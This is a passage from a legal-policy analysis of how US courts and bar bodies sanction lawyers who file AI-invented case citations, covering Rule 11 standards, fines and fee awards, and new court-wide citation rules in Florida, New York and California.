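From 1938 to 1983, courts applying Rule 11 required subjective bad faith, meaning that they asked what the lawyer actually knew and intended, and they rarely punished anyone. Under the 1983 version, they asked instead whether the lawyer had made a reasonable inquiry, an objective test, and they had to sanction every violation. Critics complained that that version discouraged lawyers from making novel arguments. In 1993 the Supreme Court kept the objective test, made sanctions optional again and added the 21-day period.

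The trouble comes from a note to the 1993 version, in which the drafting committee predicted that judges would ordinarily issue show-cause orders only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Federal appeals courts, most of which cover a multistate region called a circuit, read that phrase differently, and each court's reading binds the trial courts below it.

| What a court must find before acting on its own | Appeals courts, according to Rodriguez | A lawyer who carelessly but honestly believed that the cases were real |
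|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's inquiry was objectively unreasonable | Most, including the First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits | Can be sanctioned |
| The conduct was akin to contempt | Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh | Can be sanctioned only if the carelessness was grave |
| The lawyer acted in subjective bad faith | Second (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) | Cannot be sanctioned |

The Second Circuit adopted its test in 2003, in a dispute over pasta sauce labels. The law firm Pennie & Edmonds had let its client submit a sworn statement that the evidence strongly discredited, and the trial judge sanctioned the firm. The appeals court reversed the sanction 2–1. The majority reasoned that a lawyer who receives a show-cause order has no chance to withdraw the paper and so needs another protection. Without one, it said, lawyers would hold back legitimate arguments for fear that a judge might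 later find them unreasonable. Judge Underhill dissented, arguing that the committee's note only predicted how judges would use their power and did not restrict it.

The majority's worry has little force when a lawyer cites an invented case, because no legitimate argument depends on a decision that doesn't exist. It has more force when a lawyer cites a real case for a point it does not clearly support, since honest lawyers often disagree about what a case stands for. A court could therefore apply the objective test to invented cases and still leave lawyers room to argue about real ones.

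*United States v. Cohen* (2024) shows how careless conduct can escape sanctions under the bad-faith test. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, asked a federal court in Manhattan for relief in his own criminal case, and the motion cited three cases that did not exist. Cohen had given them to his lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz in *Mata*). As Rodriguez recounts, Schwartz believed that another lawyer working for Cohen had found the cases, and trusted that lawyer's reputation. The judge accepted this explanation, described the conduct as extreme carelessness at most, and held that the Second Circuit's test ruled out a sanction. Under the objective test, the judge would have asked whether a reasonable lawyer would cite three cases without looking them up.

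LoDuca had also trusted a colleague, but he was sanctioned under the same test. The outcomes differed mainly because of what each lawyer did next. LoDuca vouched for the cited cases a second time, despite a warning from his opponent and two court orders, and he lied to get more time. Cohen's lawyer gave an account that the judge believed.

Eight of the 50 decisions that Rodriguez collected came from courts in the Second Circuit, and lawyers escaped any sanction in two of them. Lawyers escaped entirely in only three of the other 42, including one from Virginia in which the judge had found *Cohen* instructive. These numbers are too small to prove much, but lawyers escaped sanctions more often in the Second Circuit, as one would expect. The bad-faith test still offers only partial protection at best, since courts in the circuit imposed sanctions in the other six cases.

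Gunder (2024), in *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI*, concluded that courts would generally be unable to use Rule 11 against lawyers who had relied on invented cases through mere negligence. By November 2025, courts had used it in 43 of the survey's 50 cases and had punished the lawyers under different powers in two others. Gunder was right that the rule has gaps, such as the one for disclosure disputes, but judges have mostly found a way around them.

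### What fifty federal cases cost the lawyers

One of the 50 decisions dates from 2023, six from 2024 and 43 from the first eleven months of 2025. Rodriguez left out self-represented litigants and cases in which the judge only issued a warning, so the rate of 43 sanctions in 50 cases overstates the chance that a judge will sanction a lawyer caught citing an invented case.

Courts imposed a fine in 31 of the cases, and the median total was $2,000. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. Many judges added nonmonetary sanctions, such as a training course, a letter to the client or a referral to the body that disciplines lawyers. In a Wyoming suit against Walmart, the judge sanctioned three lawyers over motions that cited eight invented cases and set the fines based on each lawyer's role. The lawyer who drafted the motions paid $3,000, and two others whose names were on them paid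 $1,000 each.

The median fine fell from $2,250 in the 12 cases that courts decided by the end of May 2025 to $1,500 in the 19 that they decided from July onwards. But judges more often made lawyers pay the other side's legal fees or costs. They did so under Rule 11 in one of the first 15 cases with a sanction and in nine of the next 28. The first figure does not include the award in *Lacey*, also among the first 15 cases, because the special master made it under other rules.

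The largest award in the survey came in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (2025), in the Southern District of Florida. A lawyer had used AI across four related cases, and seven of his filings contained invented cases or quotations. The judge dismissed the cases and ordered the lawyer to pay $85,567.75 for all the time his opponents had spent responding to those filings. For two years, the lawyer must also attach the order to any complaint he files in that district. Because the judge had acted on his own initiative, it was doubtful that Rule 11 allowed him to award fees, so he also relied on section 1927, the court's local rules and its inherent power.

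Other judges have been less careful about the limits of the rule. A Michigan judge acknowledged that a penalty should ordinarily go to the court, but ordered the lawyer to pay $1,485 of the other side's costs because he preferred to give the money to the party the misconduct had injured.

Fee awards move sanctions closer to liability in Shavell's sense because they depend on the harm, or at least on the part of it that consists of legal expenses. The filings in *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), an Oklahoma case, contained 28 false or misleading citations. Fines on three lawyers totaled $6,000, and the other side's fees and costs came to $23,495.90. The fines alone would have covered about a quarter of those expenses.

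The totals have since gone higher. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, two orders added up to about $110,000.

Judges can also decide the case against the lawyer's client. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), a federal judge in New York entered judgment against a defendant because its lawyer kept citing cases that did not exist. This sanction works even when the lawyer has no money, but it falls on the client. Rule 11 forbids courts to fine a represented client for the lawyer's bad legal arguments, yet losing the case may harm the client far more than a fine would. The client may then have to sue the lawyer to recover anything.

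A suspension puts the loss on the lawyer instead. Nebraska suspended Greg Lake over a brief with invented citations. Federal judges usually leave suspension to the states, because the states issue the general licence to practise. The judges can remove a lawyer from a case before them, as several did in the survey, or refer the order to the state's disciplinary body. Suspension deters even a lawyer who could afford a fine, because it stops the lawyer's income and future clients can see the reason for it.

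### The appeals courts in early 2026

Within five weeks in early 2026, three federal appeals courts sanctioned lawyers for invented citations. The penalties ranged from $1,000 to more than $30,000 and were higher for lawyers who cooperated less.

The Tenth Circuit imposed the mildest of these sanctions on 9 February. Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer pursuing her own discrimination claims against Frontier Airlines, admitted that she had used AI to draft a brief that cited several nonexistent cases. The court fined her $1,000 and sent its order to the disciplinary authorities in Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026).

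Nine days later, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a Dallas lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500 over a reply brief that contained invented quotations and citations. The brief was part of an appeal against a trial judge's order that the plaintiff's side pay fees for bringing a baseless claim of identity theft. The appeals court issued a show-cause order about the brief on 18 December 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1453* (2026). It fined Hersh even though it had set aside the trial judge's sanctions in January, partly because Rule 11 requires notice before a court imposes them, as Casemine's *Pre-Deprivation Notice Required for Rule 11 Sanctions* explains.

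The court found that Hersh had used AI to draft much, if not all, of the brief, had not checked the result, and had not been forthcoming when the court asked for an explanation. Legal Newsline reported that she first denied using AI, then said that she had used it only to tidy her prose and that the false citations came from publicly available sources. She might have avoided the sanction if she had been frank.

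*Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) concerns three Sixth Circuit appeals in lawsuits over a Tennessee town's fireworks show. The judges found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in the briefs, not counting possible typing errors, and the lawyers offered no explanation. In one brief, they complained that a trial judge had sanctioned the plaintiff's side without warning, although the city had asked for those sanctions in a written motion.

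The court ordered the two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to supply copies of every case they had cited, name who had written the briefs, and explain whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. They answered none of these questions and replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it, that it reflected illegal private communications, and that the court wanted to harass them.

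The Sixth Circuit applies the objective test under Rule 11, but that rule was written for trial courts. The appeals judges instead used a separate rule that lets them award an opponent legal fees and up to double costs when an appeal is frivolous. Bush distinguished an appeal that nobody could reasonably have brought from one that the lawyers argued frivolously. Whiting may have had a reasonable argument on appeal, but his lawyers supported it with invented law, which was enough for sanctions without a finding of intent.

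That separate rule does not allow fines, so the court also used its inherent power, which does require bad faith. It found that any reasonable lawyer would know a case with only imaginary support is meritless, and that the two men had used the courts to seek a result the law did not allow. It also counted their refusal to explain themselves against them. Each had to pay $15,000, and together they owed the other side's full legal fees on appeal and double its costs, according to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026).

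In the court's view, a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source. The court therefore did not need to find that Irion and Egli had used AI, and it never expressly did. This rule makes sanctions much easier to impose, because a lawyer gains nothing by refusing to say where an invented case came from. The duty will also still apply when the tools change.

A month later, the Sixth Circuit went into more detail in *United States v. Farris*, listing six steps that lawyers should take when they use AI tools, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*. Although the judges were deciding one case, other lawyers can use the list to see in advance what a reasonable inquiry involves, which moves a vague standard closer to a rule.

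Trial judges have also relied on the Fifth Circuit's ruling. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), the judge cited *Fletcher* in saying that a lawyer's duty is the same with or without AI. The lawyer, pleading extreme remorse, asked for a sanction of $1,000, which is the most common fine in the survey by Rodriguez (nine of the 31).

### Similar filings, different outcomes

Rodriguez describes the courts' approach as inconsistent, and a count of the invented cases seems to support this. In five of the decisions he collected, the lawyer had cited exactly three cases that did not exist.

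| Case | Trial court | What the judge had to find | Outcome under Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cohen* (2024) | Southern New York | Bad faith | No sanction |
| *Hall* (2025) | Eastern New York | Bad faith | No sanction |
| *Cojom* (2025) | Connecticut | Bad faith | $500 |
| *Nora* (2025) | Eastern Louisiana | Unreasonable inquiry | $1,000, training and a disciplinary referral |
| *Oneto* (2025) | Northern California | Conduct akin to contempt | $1,000, training, and notice to the client and the state bar |

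The five outcomes differ by only $1,000 in monetary penalties, but the other consequences matter more. A disciplinary referral can put a lawyer's licence at risk, and the lawyer may have to disclose it for years. Only the Louisiana judge made a referral, although the California judge required notice to the state bar. The three lawyers in the Second Circuit faced neither. Differences in the legal test probably explain part of this variation, particularly in *Hall*, where the judge compared the facts to *Cohen* and found no bad faith. They cannot explain why *Cojom* ended in a fine and *Cohen* did not, because the same appeals court's test governed both cases.

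The number of invented cases is a poor measure of misconduct, though, and most of the wide gaps between sanctions have better explanations. Candour accounts for much of the difference between the three appeals rulings of 2026. Amarsingh admitted what she had done, Hersh gave shifting accounts, and Irion and Egli attacked the court for asking. The *Whiting* briefs also contained far more errors than a single lapse could explain.

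Repeated defective filings explain other sanctions. The *ByoPlanet* lawyer filed seven defective papers, and the lawyers in *Mattox* filed eleven. A lawyer who files one bad brief may not have known that a chatbot can invent a case, but can't claim that after an opponent or a judge has pointed out the first invented case.

Judges are also more lenient with lawyers who correct their mistakes. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (2025), an Oregon judge imposed no sanctions for citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the argument, because the lawyers had already taken corrective steps and proposed more. *Couvrette*, with its total of about $110,000, came from the same federal district, so a difference between circuits cannot explain the gap.

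Courts should punish the original carelessness in every case and punish hiding it much more heavily, a pattern that the Tenth and Fifth Circuits' rulings roughly fit. A lawyer who confesses promptly has still wasted the opponent's time and put the court at risk of relying on invented law. If confession reliably reduces the sanction to $1,000 or less, a busy lawyer might decide that checking citations isn't worth the hours. But punishing frank and evasive lawyers alike would encourage lawyers to do what Schwartz and LoDuca did in *Mata*, where the cover-up took up far more of the court's time than an early admission would have.

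Harm is the hardest factor to judge because fee awards depend on the opponent as well as the offender. Two lawyers who file identical briefs could owe very different sums if one faced a solo practitioner and the other a large firm that assigned three people to the problem. That difference is fair under a system of liability, but it is harder to defend under a rule whose sanctions are meant only to deter.

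The lawyers' conduct does not explain two remaining differences. The first is whether the opponent recovers its costs. Avianca got nothing because it did not ask, while the party in the Michigan case recovered its costs because the judge preferred that result to the ordinary one. The second is that courts disagree about the fault required for sanctions. A lawyer in Manhattan who honestly relies on invented cases supplied by a colleague has a defence to a judge's show-cause order that a lawyer in New Orleans lacks, although both signed their briefs under the same national rule. Rodriguez wants the rule's drafters to resolve this by adding the objective test to its text.

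## Judges' standing orders and bar guidance in the United States

Individual judges set their own rules on AI without waiting for the drafters of Rule 11. On 27 May 2023, the New York Times reported on Castel's show-cause order. Three days later Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in northern Texas, issued the first standing order on generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. Everyone who appeared before him had to certify either that generative AI would not draft any part of a filing, or that a person would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. He said he would strike filings from anyone who did not submit the certificate.

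Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, trace the orders that followed. On 6 June, Judge Michael Baylson, in eastern Pennsylvania, required filers to disclose any use of AI, generative or not, and to certify that every citation was accurate. By 8 June, Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Chicago, had required filers to disclose which tool they had used and how. Judge Stephen Vaden, of the federal Court of International Trade, was more concerned about leaks. He required filers to name the program, identify the passages it had drafted and certify that using it had not exposed confidential business information.

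These orders came before the first sanction, which Castel imposed on the lawyers in *Mata* on 22 June, but they bound only people with cases before four judges. By early 2024 at least 21 federal trial judges had issued orders on AI, according to a Bloomberg Law count cited by the legal writer David Lat in *New Court Rules For AI*.

### Six types of order

In *New Governance and New Technologies*, Brescia (2024) sorted the federal orders and local rules into six types, from least to most intrusive.

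| Type | Example | What the filer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or reminder | Judge Johnston, northern Illinois | Obey Rule 11 and the other existing rules when using AI |
| Disclosure and certification of accuracy | Judge Martínez-Olguín, northern California | Certify that the lead trial lawyer has personally verified any AI-generated content, and keep a record of all prompts |
| Certification of a check against reliable sources | Judge Starr, northern Texas | Certify that a person will check AI-drafted text against law reports or a legal database |
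| Detailed disclosure | Judge Padin, New Jersey | Name the program, identify the part it drafted and certify that a person diligently reviewed it |
| Disclosure of the tool and certification of citations | Judge Kobayashi, Hawaii | Name the tool and certify the accuracy of everything it drafted, including all citations |
| Prohibition | Judge Newman, southern Ohio | Use no generative AI to prepare filings, and report other filers who appear to have used it |

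The types overlap. Brescia lists an order by Jeffrey Cole, another Chicago magistrate judge, among the reminders, although it requires parties to disclose any use of AI. Whether an order requires disclosure or checking matters more than how it is classified, because parties can disclose that they used AI without looking up the cited cases, which they must do to certify accuracy.

Orders that ban AI are the hardest to interpret. Michelle Yeary, who surveyed judges' orders for the Drug & Device Law blog in April 2026, notes that Newman exempts information from legal search engines, internet search engines and Microsoft's office software. Many of those products now include generative AI, so a lawyer can't easily tell what he still forbids. The federal court for western North Carolina requires filers to certify that they used no AI for research, except AI built into traditional legal research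 tools.

That exception assumes the traditional tools are safe. Demir cites a test in which commercial legal research tools, some marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

The federal court for eastern Missouri bars self-represented litigants from using generative AI to draft any part of a filing, though these litigants have the fewest other ways to get help.

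### The case against judge-by-judge orders

Grimm is a retired federal judge, and his co-authors work in computer science. They object mainly that the orders repeat duties lawyers already have. Rule 11 and its counterpart for disclosure disputes bind lawyers, and professional conduct rules require competence and honesty towards the court. They wrote that if the existing penalties do not deter a lawyer, it is hard to imagine what one judge's order would add.

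They also found some orders vague. Baylson's order covered all AI, so a lawyer who had edited a brief with Grammarly, a writing assistant, could not tell whether to report it. They also asked whether lawyers would have to report using the AI features in legal databases, which they thought carried no risk of fake citations. The tests that Demir cites have since undermined that assumption, but it has become harder to define which tools an order covers as generative AI has spread into ordinary software.

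Conflicting orders within a single district create work even for careful lawyers. In the federal district that includes Chicago, Johnston only reminds filers of the existing rules, Cole and Fuentes require disclosure, and Sharon Coleman forbids using AI to draft memoranda. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) adds that lawyers may not know whether they can use AI at all until the court assigns a judge.

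Grossman and colleagues also feared that the orders would discourage the use of helpful tools, especially by people who cannot afford a lawyer. A chatbot can help them turn a grievance into a readable complaint. Lawyers worry instead that disclosure can expose private preparation that opponents normally cannot see. A record of every prompt, which Martínez-Olguín requires, could reveal a lawyer's whole strategy if a court ordered its release.

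Their position on self-represented litigants is not entirely consistent. They most feared discouraging these litigants, yet would let courts require them to disclose AI help, just as some bar committees require disclosure when a lawyer has secretly drafted a litigant's papers. The compromise makes some sense, because a judge has more reason to check citations from someone with no legal training, but it singles out the group with the least choice about which tools to use.

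Lat objected that a few highly unusual fiascos did not justify new burdens on every lawyer. That was a fair point in early 2024, but the public tracker Demir uses has since listed 1,264 matters from 2026 alone.

Grossman and colleagues recommend court-wide local rules instead of separate standing orders. Lawyers could use the public comment period to ask whether a proposed rule covers tools like Grammarly, before anyone risked a sanction by guessing wrong. Grossman and colleagues also recommend that courts post warnings on their websites and leave most of the teaching to bar associations. They see no harm in a judge's order that merely warns about the risks of AI.

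### Experiments and court-wide rules

Brescia considers the variety useful. If one judge requires disclosure and another forbids AI, courts can see which approach works better and use the results to write rules for a district, a state court system or the whole federal judiciary. Starr's order invited parties who thought a platform was accurate enough for legal briefs to explain why.

To learn which standing orders work, someone has to count the faulty filings under each type of order and in courtrooms without one. Brescia reported in 2024 that courts with these orders did not appear to have received any faulty filings, but noted that the orders covered so few cases that this could be a coincidence.

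Some districts adopted court-wide rules. The Eastern District of Texas amended its local rules in October 2023 to remind lawyers and self-represented litigants that they must verify computer-generated content. The Northern District, where Starr sits, now requires anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on the first page, under a separate heading. According to Yeary, the judge may also ask which parts the AI prepared. Her survey still lists a certificate that Matthew Kacsmaryk, another judge in the district, requires in his cases, so the district rule has not replaced every judge's requirements.

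The federal districts of Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output, according to National Law Review. Hawaii's requirement resembles Kobayashi's order but applies no matter which judge hears the case.

The Illinois Supreme Court advised state judges not to require disclosure, because it considered the professional conduct rules sufficient. The advice was not binding, and several Illinois judges required disclosure anyway. The court also has no authority over federal judges such as Cole and Fuentes. Practice in Illinois therefore varied by judge despite the statewide policy, whereas lawyers in Nebraska and Hawaii can learn the requirement before they file.

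### The Fifth Circuit's abandoned rule

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, tried the procedure that Grossman and colleagues recommend. In November 2023 it published a draft rule, and its *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* invited comments until 4 January 2024. The proposal would have added a sentence to the certificate that filers already sign confirming that they followed formal rules such as word limits. Lawyers and self-represented litigants would have certified either that they had used no generative AI to draft the document, or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, including the citations and legal analysis, and approved it.

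Bloomberg Law reported that most of the lawyers who commented opposed the change. One commenter Brescia quotes dismissed AI rules as a passing fad, like pet rocks and fidget spinners. Another called the proposal too lenient because it would let any human do the review, and feared that courts would come to accept this as the standard of care. Someone else pointed out that lawyers had miscited cases long before ChatGPT, and wanted the certificate to cover research from any source. An article in Texas Lawbook warned of satellite litigation, in which the parties argue about a certificate instead of the case.

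In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided not to adopt a special rule on AI "at this time". *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminds filers to check their papers carefully and warns that "I used AI" will not excuse otherwise sanctionable conduct. For the duty of accuracy, the notice cites a federal rule on bankruptcy appeals, apparently by mistake, which lends some support to the comment about miscitation before ChatGPT. That comment has held up best, and the Sixth Circuit took the same view two years later in *Whiting*.

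The consultation took more than six months and did not change what filers had to do. The comments exposed a weakness that the court could have addressed by extending the certificate to all citations, but it chose to rely on existing duties.

### The American Bar Association's advice

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary national association of lawyers. In July 2024, its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies the ABA's existing Model Rules of Professional Conduct to generative AI. Lawyers must understand what a tool can and cannot do, and must check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. Before submitting anything to a court, they must review the output, including the citations, and correct any errors.

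The opinion also covers risks besides invented cases. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into a tool that learns from its users' input, and a standard clause in the client's contract is not enough. Managers must set clear AI policies for their firms. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spent, not for the hours the tool saved.

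The opinion binds no one directly because the ABA does not license lawyers. States license them under their own conduct rules, which most states base on the ABA's model. A state cannot discipline a lawyer merely for ignoring the opinion, but its disciplinary body can use the opinion to interpret the state's rule on competence. Judges can use it similarly when applying Rule 11.

Bar associations continue to publish such advice. On 31 October 2026 another voluntary body approved the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 96-page document with separate guidelines on verification, fees and the use of AI to record conversations. Bar guidance can be longer and more detailed than a judge's order, and a committee can revise it without asking a court or legislature.

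### California's move from advice to duty

The State Bar of California, a public body that regulates the state's lawyers, had already published practical guidance on generative AI by August 2025. On 22 August, the state's supreme court wrote to the State Bar, directing it to consider putting the guidance's principles into the Rules of Professional Conduct. The State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would amend six rules, including rule 3.3 on candour towards courts.

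A new comment on rule 3.3 would say that candour includes verifying that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Lawyers would have to ensure that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", whether or not AI produced it, so the comment would cover false quotations and misattributed cases as well as invented ones. It could also weaken the familiar excuse that a lawyer trusted a chatbot and so did not *knowingly* make a false statement of law, which is what the rule forbids.

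The change is limited because in California a comment guides the interpretation of a rule but cannot itself be the basis for discipline, so the State Bar would still have to prove a breach of the rule. A second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and in October Demir described the amendments as not yet adopted. The State Bar's board must still consider them, and any change needs the supreme court's approval, according to the State Bar of California's *Board Recommends NextGen Uniform Bar Exam 2028*.

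On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed a bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), that forbids court papers from containing any citation that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires lawyers to tell the court when they have used generative AI for a document they submit. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports the law firm Holland & Knight's reading that the verification duty covers every citation, including those from a junior lawyer or an earlier brief.

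The statute has two weaknesses. Its citation duty applies to lawyers but not to people who represent themselves. It is also part of the state's equivalent of Rule 11, which is more lenient than the federal version. A California filer who withdraws or corrects a paper within 21 days can avoid sanctions under that section even if the judge started the process. The State Bar can still bring disciplinary charges against a lawyer who cites an invented case and promptly corrects it.

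### Does disclosure add anything to Rule 11?

Critics have said since the first standing orders that these measures duplicate existing rules. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* reports that one academic called the California statute largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Existing duties do have some force. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* describes a disciplinary case over allegedly nonexistent citations that the State Bar brought before any of the new provisions applied.

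National Law Review argues that a lawyer who recklessly files unchecked citations already violates Rule 11, and that a second duty would not change that lawyer's behaviour. This is probably right about someone who signs papers without reading them, because that person will sign the certificate the same way.

A certificate can still make the breach easier to punish. Lawyers can dispute whether they met Rule 11's standard, but a statement that the signer personally opened every case is either true or false. This matters most under the Second Circuit's bad-faith test, because a false certificate would give a judge evidence of bad faith dating from the day of filing. John Cronan, a federal judge in Manhattan, goes further and requires filers who use AI to describe in detail how they verified its output, which makes it hard for a lawyer who invented those details to claim an honest mistake.

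The Fifth Circuit was still able to fine Heather Hersh in *Fletcher* after abandoning its proposed certificate, but the case shows what the certificate could have added. Both statements it offered would have been false for Hersh's brief, so the court would have had a false statement from her before it questioned her.

Most of these certificates do not cover filers who are unaware that AI was involved. Michael Cohen's lawyer, for example, could truthfully have certified that he had used no AI, and the K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey* did not know that their colleague had used it. A duty to verify every citation, like California's, would have covered all of them.

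Disclosure can also help a judge choose which briefs to check, but this benefit shrinks as AI use spreads. Suppose 2 of every 100 briefs cite cases that AI invented. If lawyers used AI for 20 of the 100 and disclosed it, the judge could find both faulty briefs by checking those 20. If they used it for 90, disclosure would spare the judge only 10 checks.

The orders are probably most useful to people who do not know that chatbots invent quotations and citations. Starr required his certificate at the start of a case, so a self-represented litigant would learn of the risk before drafting most of the papers. Filers also had to certify that they had read his requirements, which helps to prove that they had actual notice of the order. A plain warning would give litigants the same information about the risk without requiring anyone to disclose which tool they had used.

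National Law Review would replace disclosure with a requirement to attach a copy of every cited case, and the electronic filing system would reject any brief missing a copy. The argument is that an invented case has no text to attach, but the lawyers in *Mata* gave Judge Castel text that ChatGPT had written for several of their invented cases. To catch fake text, the system would have to check each citation against an independent database, not against files the filer supplies.

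## Florida, New York and the Tenth Circuit: court-wide citation rules in 2026

In spring 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced the separate AI orders of the state's trial judges with a single rule. New York's court system and the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, also adopted court-wide measures that year. All three let people use AI to prepare court papers. Florida's rule binds everyone who files in the state's courts, whether or not they use AI, while the Tenth Circuit's binds only filers who use it. New York published a model rule that takes effect only when a judge adopts it.

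### Florida's local orders

Florida groups its trial courts into judicial circuits, each covering one or more counties. In the months before May 2026, several circuits ordered filers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their papers were accurate, and threatened sanctions for breaches. Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz called these orders reasonable in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), but complained that they had created "a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations".

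The Eighteenth Circuit, which covers Brevard and Seminole counties, had one of these orders. It dealt with lawyers and self-represented litigants disclosing their use of generative AI in pleadings, motions, memoranda and proposed orders. A lawyer who also had cases in a neighbouring circuit could face a different requirement there, or none.

### The addition to Rule 2.515

On 28 May 2026 all seven justices of the Supreme Court of Florida agreed to amend the state's rule on signatures (*In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). Under the old text, anyone who signed and filed a document represented that they had read it, that they were not filing it to cause delay, and that there were good grounds for it "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The amendment adds a fourth representation, that the legal authorities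 in the document "exist and are accurately cited". It applies to both lawyers and self-represented litigants. The rule itself does not mention AI, so it also covers an invented case that a lawyer copied from someone else's brief.

If a filing is inconsistent with any of these representations, a judge may impose sanctions after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond. Sanctions include a reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissing the case, and costs and legal fees. The same sanctions are available whether the judge acts alone or a party requests them. Under federal Rule 11, by contrast, an opponent who merely points out invented cases usually cannot recover the cost of finding them. The new Florida text also lacks Rule 11's 21-day period for avoiding sanctions by withdrawing the paper.

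The phrase "exist and are accurately cited" clearly covers invented cases. It probably also covers false quotations, although a lawyer could argue that "cited" refers only to the names, volume and page. It is less clear whether the phrase covers misattributed cases, because the justices did not say whether a citation is accurate when the case exists but does not support the argument. California's proposed comment on candour expressly covers misattributed cases. Read literally, Florida's wording even covers a mistyped page number. Judges can excuse such errors only because the rule says they "may" impose sanctions.

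### The companion order

The order Muñiz signed the same day bars Florida's courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy by any means, including local orders, court policies and judges' own procedures. The courts may still teach people about AI, warn them about sanctions and control how court employees use it.

This order did more than the amendment to make the state's requirements uniform. The justices could have ended the patchwork just by banning local requirements and relying on the existing duty to have good grounds. If they had only amended the rule, filers would have had a statewide duty on top of the local ones, much as happened in the federal courts of northern Texas.

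Uniformity has a drawback for people who do not know that chatbots invent cases. A disclosure requirement can prompt them to ask why the court asks about AI. Anyone who files a document in Florida automatically makes the new representation, so a self-represented litigant can make it without having heard of it. The companion order allows but does not require courts to put a warning on their filing pages. The order also ends the local experiments that Brescia valued, before anyone had compared their results.

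### Adopting first and consulting afterwards

The Florida justices acted on their own motion, without first publishing a draft. The amendment took effect at 12:01 a.m. on 15 June, 18 days after they announced it, and a motion for rehearing could not delay it. Because nobody had been able to comment beforehand, the justices accepted comments for 75 days and allowed commenters to request oral argument. The comment period closed on 11 August, eight weeks after the rule took effect.

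The local orders disappeared even faster. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) rescinded its order on 1 June. For the next two weeks, neither the local requirement nor the new statewide one applied to filers in Brevard and Seminole counties, although the older parts of Rule 2.515 still did.

The justices gained speed and certainty by acting without consulting first. The Fifth Circuit took more than six months to decide on its own proposed certificate and adopted no rule. It received comments from both individual lawyers and large firms such as Norton Rose Fulbright (Fifth Circuit, 2024). One early email had the subject line "5th Cir bans GenAI", although the draft would have allowed AI text that a human had reviewed. A short consultation in Florida could have revealed similar misreadings, and someone would probably have asked what "accurately cited"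 means. That question may now be raised first by filers facing sanctions.

Consulting after the amendment was adopted also limited what commenters could achieve. By August the circuits had been ordered to drop their own requirements, so repealing the amendment would not have restored the old system. The court also invited comments only on the amendment, not on the companion order that took away local judges' power to require disclosure.

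The lack of consultation matters little for the core duty, because nobody has a legitimate interest in citing a nonexistent case. It is harder to justify for the ban on disclosure requirements, because reasonable judges had adopted such requirements and might have had useful evidence about them. There was also no emergency, since several circuits already had their own orders and every filer already had to have good grounds.

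### New York's optional rule

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), dated 25 March, added Part 161 to the system's rules from 1 June. Part 161 covers civil and criminal cases in all the system's courts. Its policy is that courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI or require them to disclose it, because the same existing duties apply to every paper, however they prepared it.

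Part 161 lets a court adopt a "part rule", which governs a particular judge's courtroom, and encourages courts that want one to use the model in an appendix. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review it carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. By signing the paper, they certify that they have reviewed it and that it contains no such material. A judge who finds otherwise may impose a "sanction or other remedial action", which the model does not specify.

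The court system overstates the measure in its notice *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). It writes that Part 161 requires lawyers who use AI to carry out this review, but that wording appears only in the optional model. A careful lawyer would check the citations anyway, but a judge who has not adopted the model and wants to sanction someone must rely on the state's older rule against frivolous conduct.

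New York did publish its proposal before adopting it. According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, the advisory committee behind the proposal described it as extending an existing obligation to AI, not creating a new duty. The definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that humans set. That could include predictive text and the ranking of results in a legal database, so nearly every paper filed in a courtroom with the model rule might count as AI-assisted.

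### The Tenth Circuit's certificate

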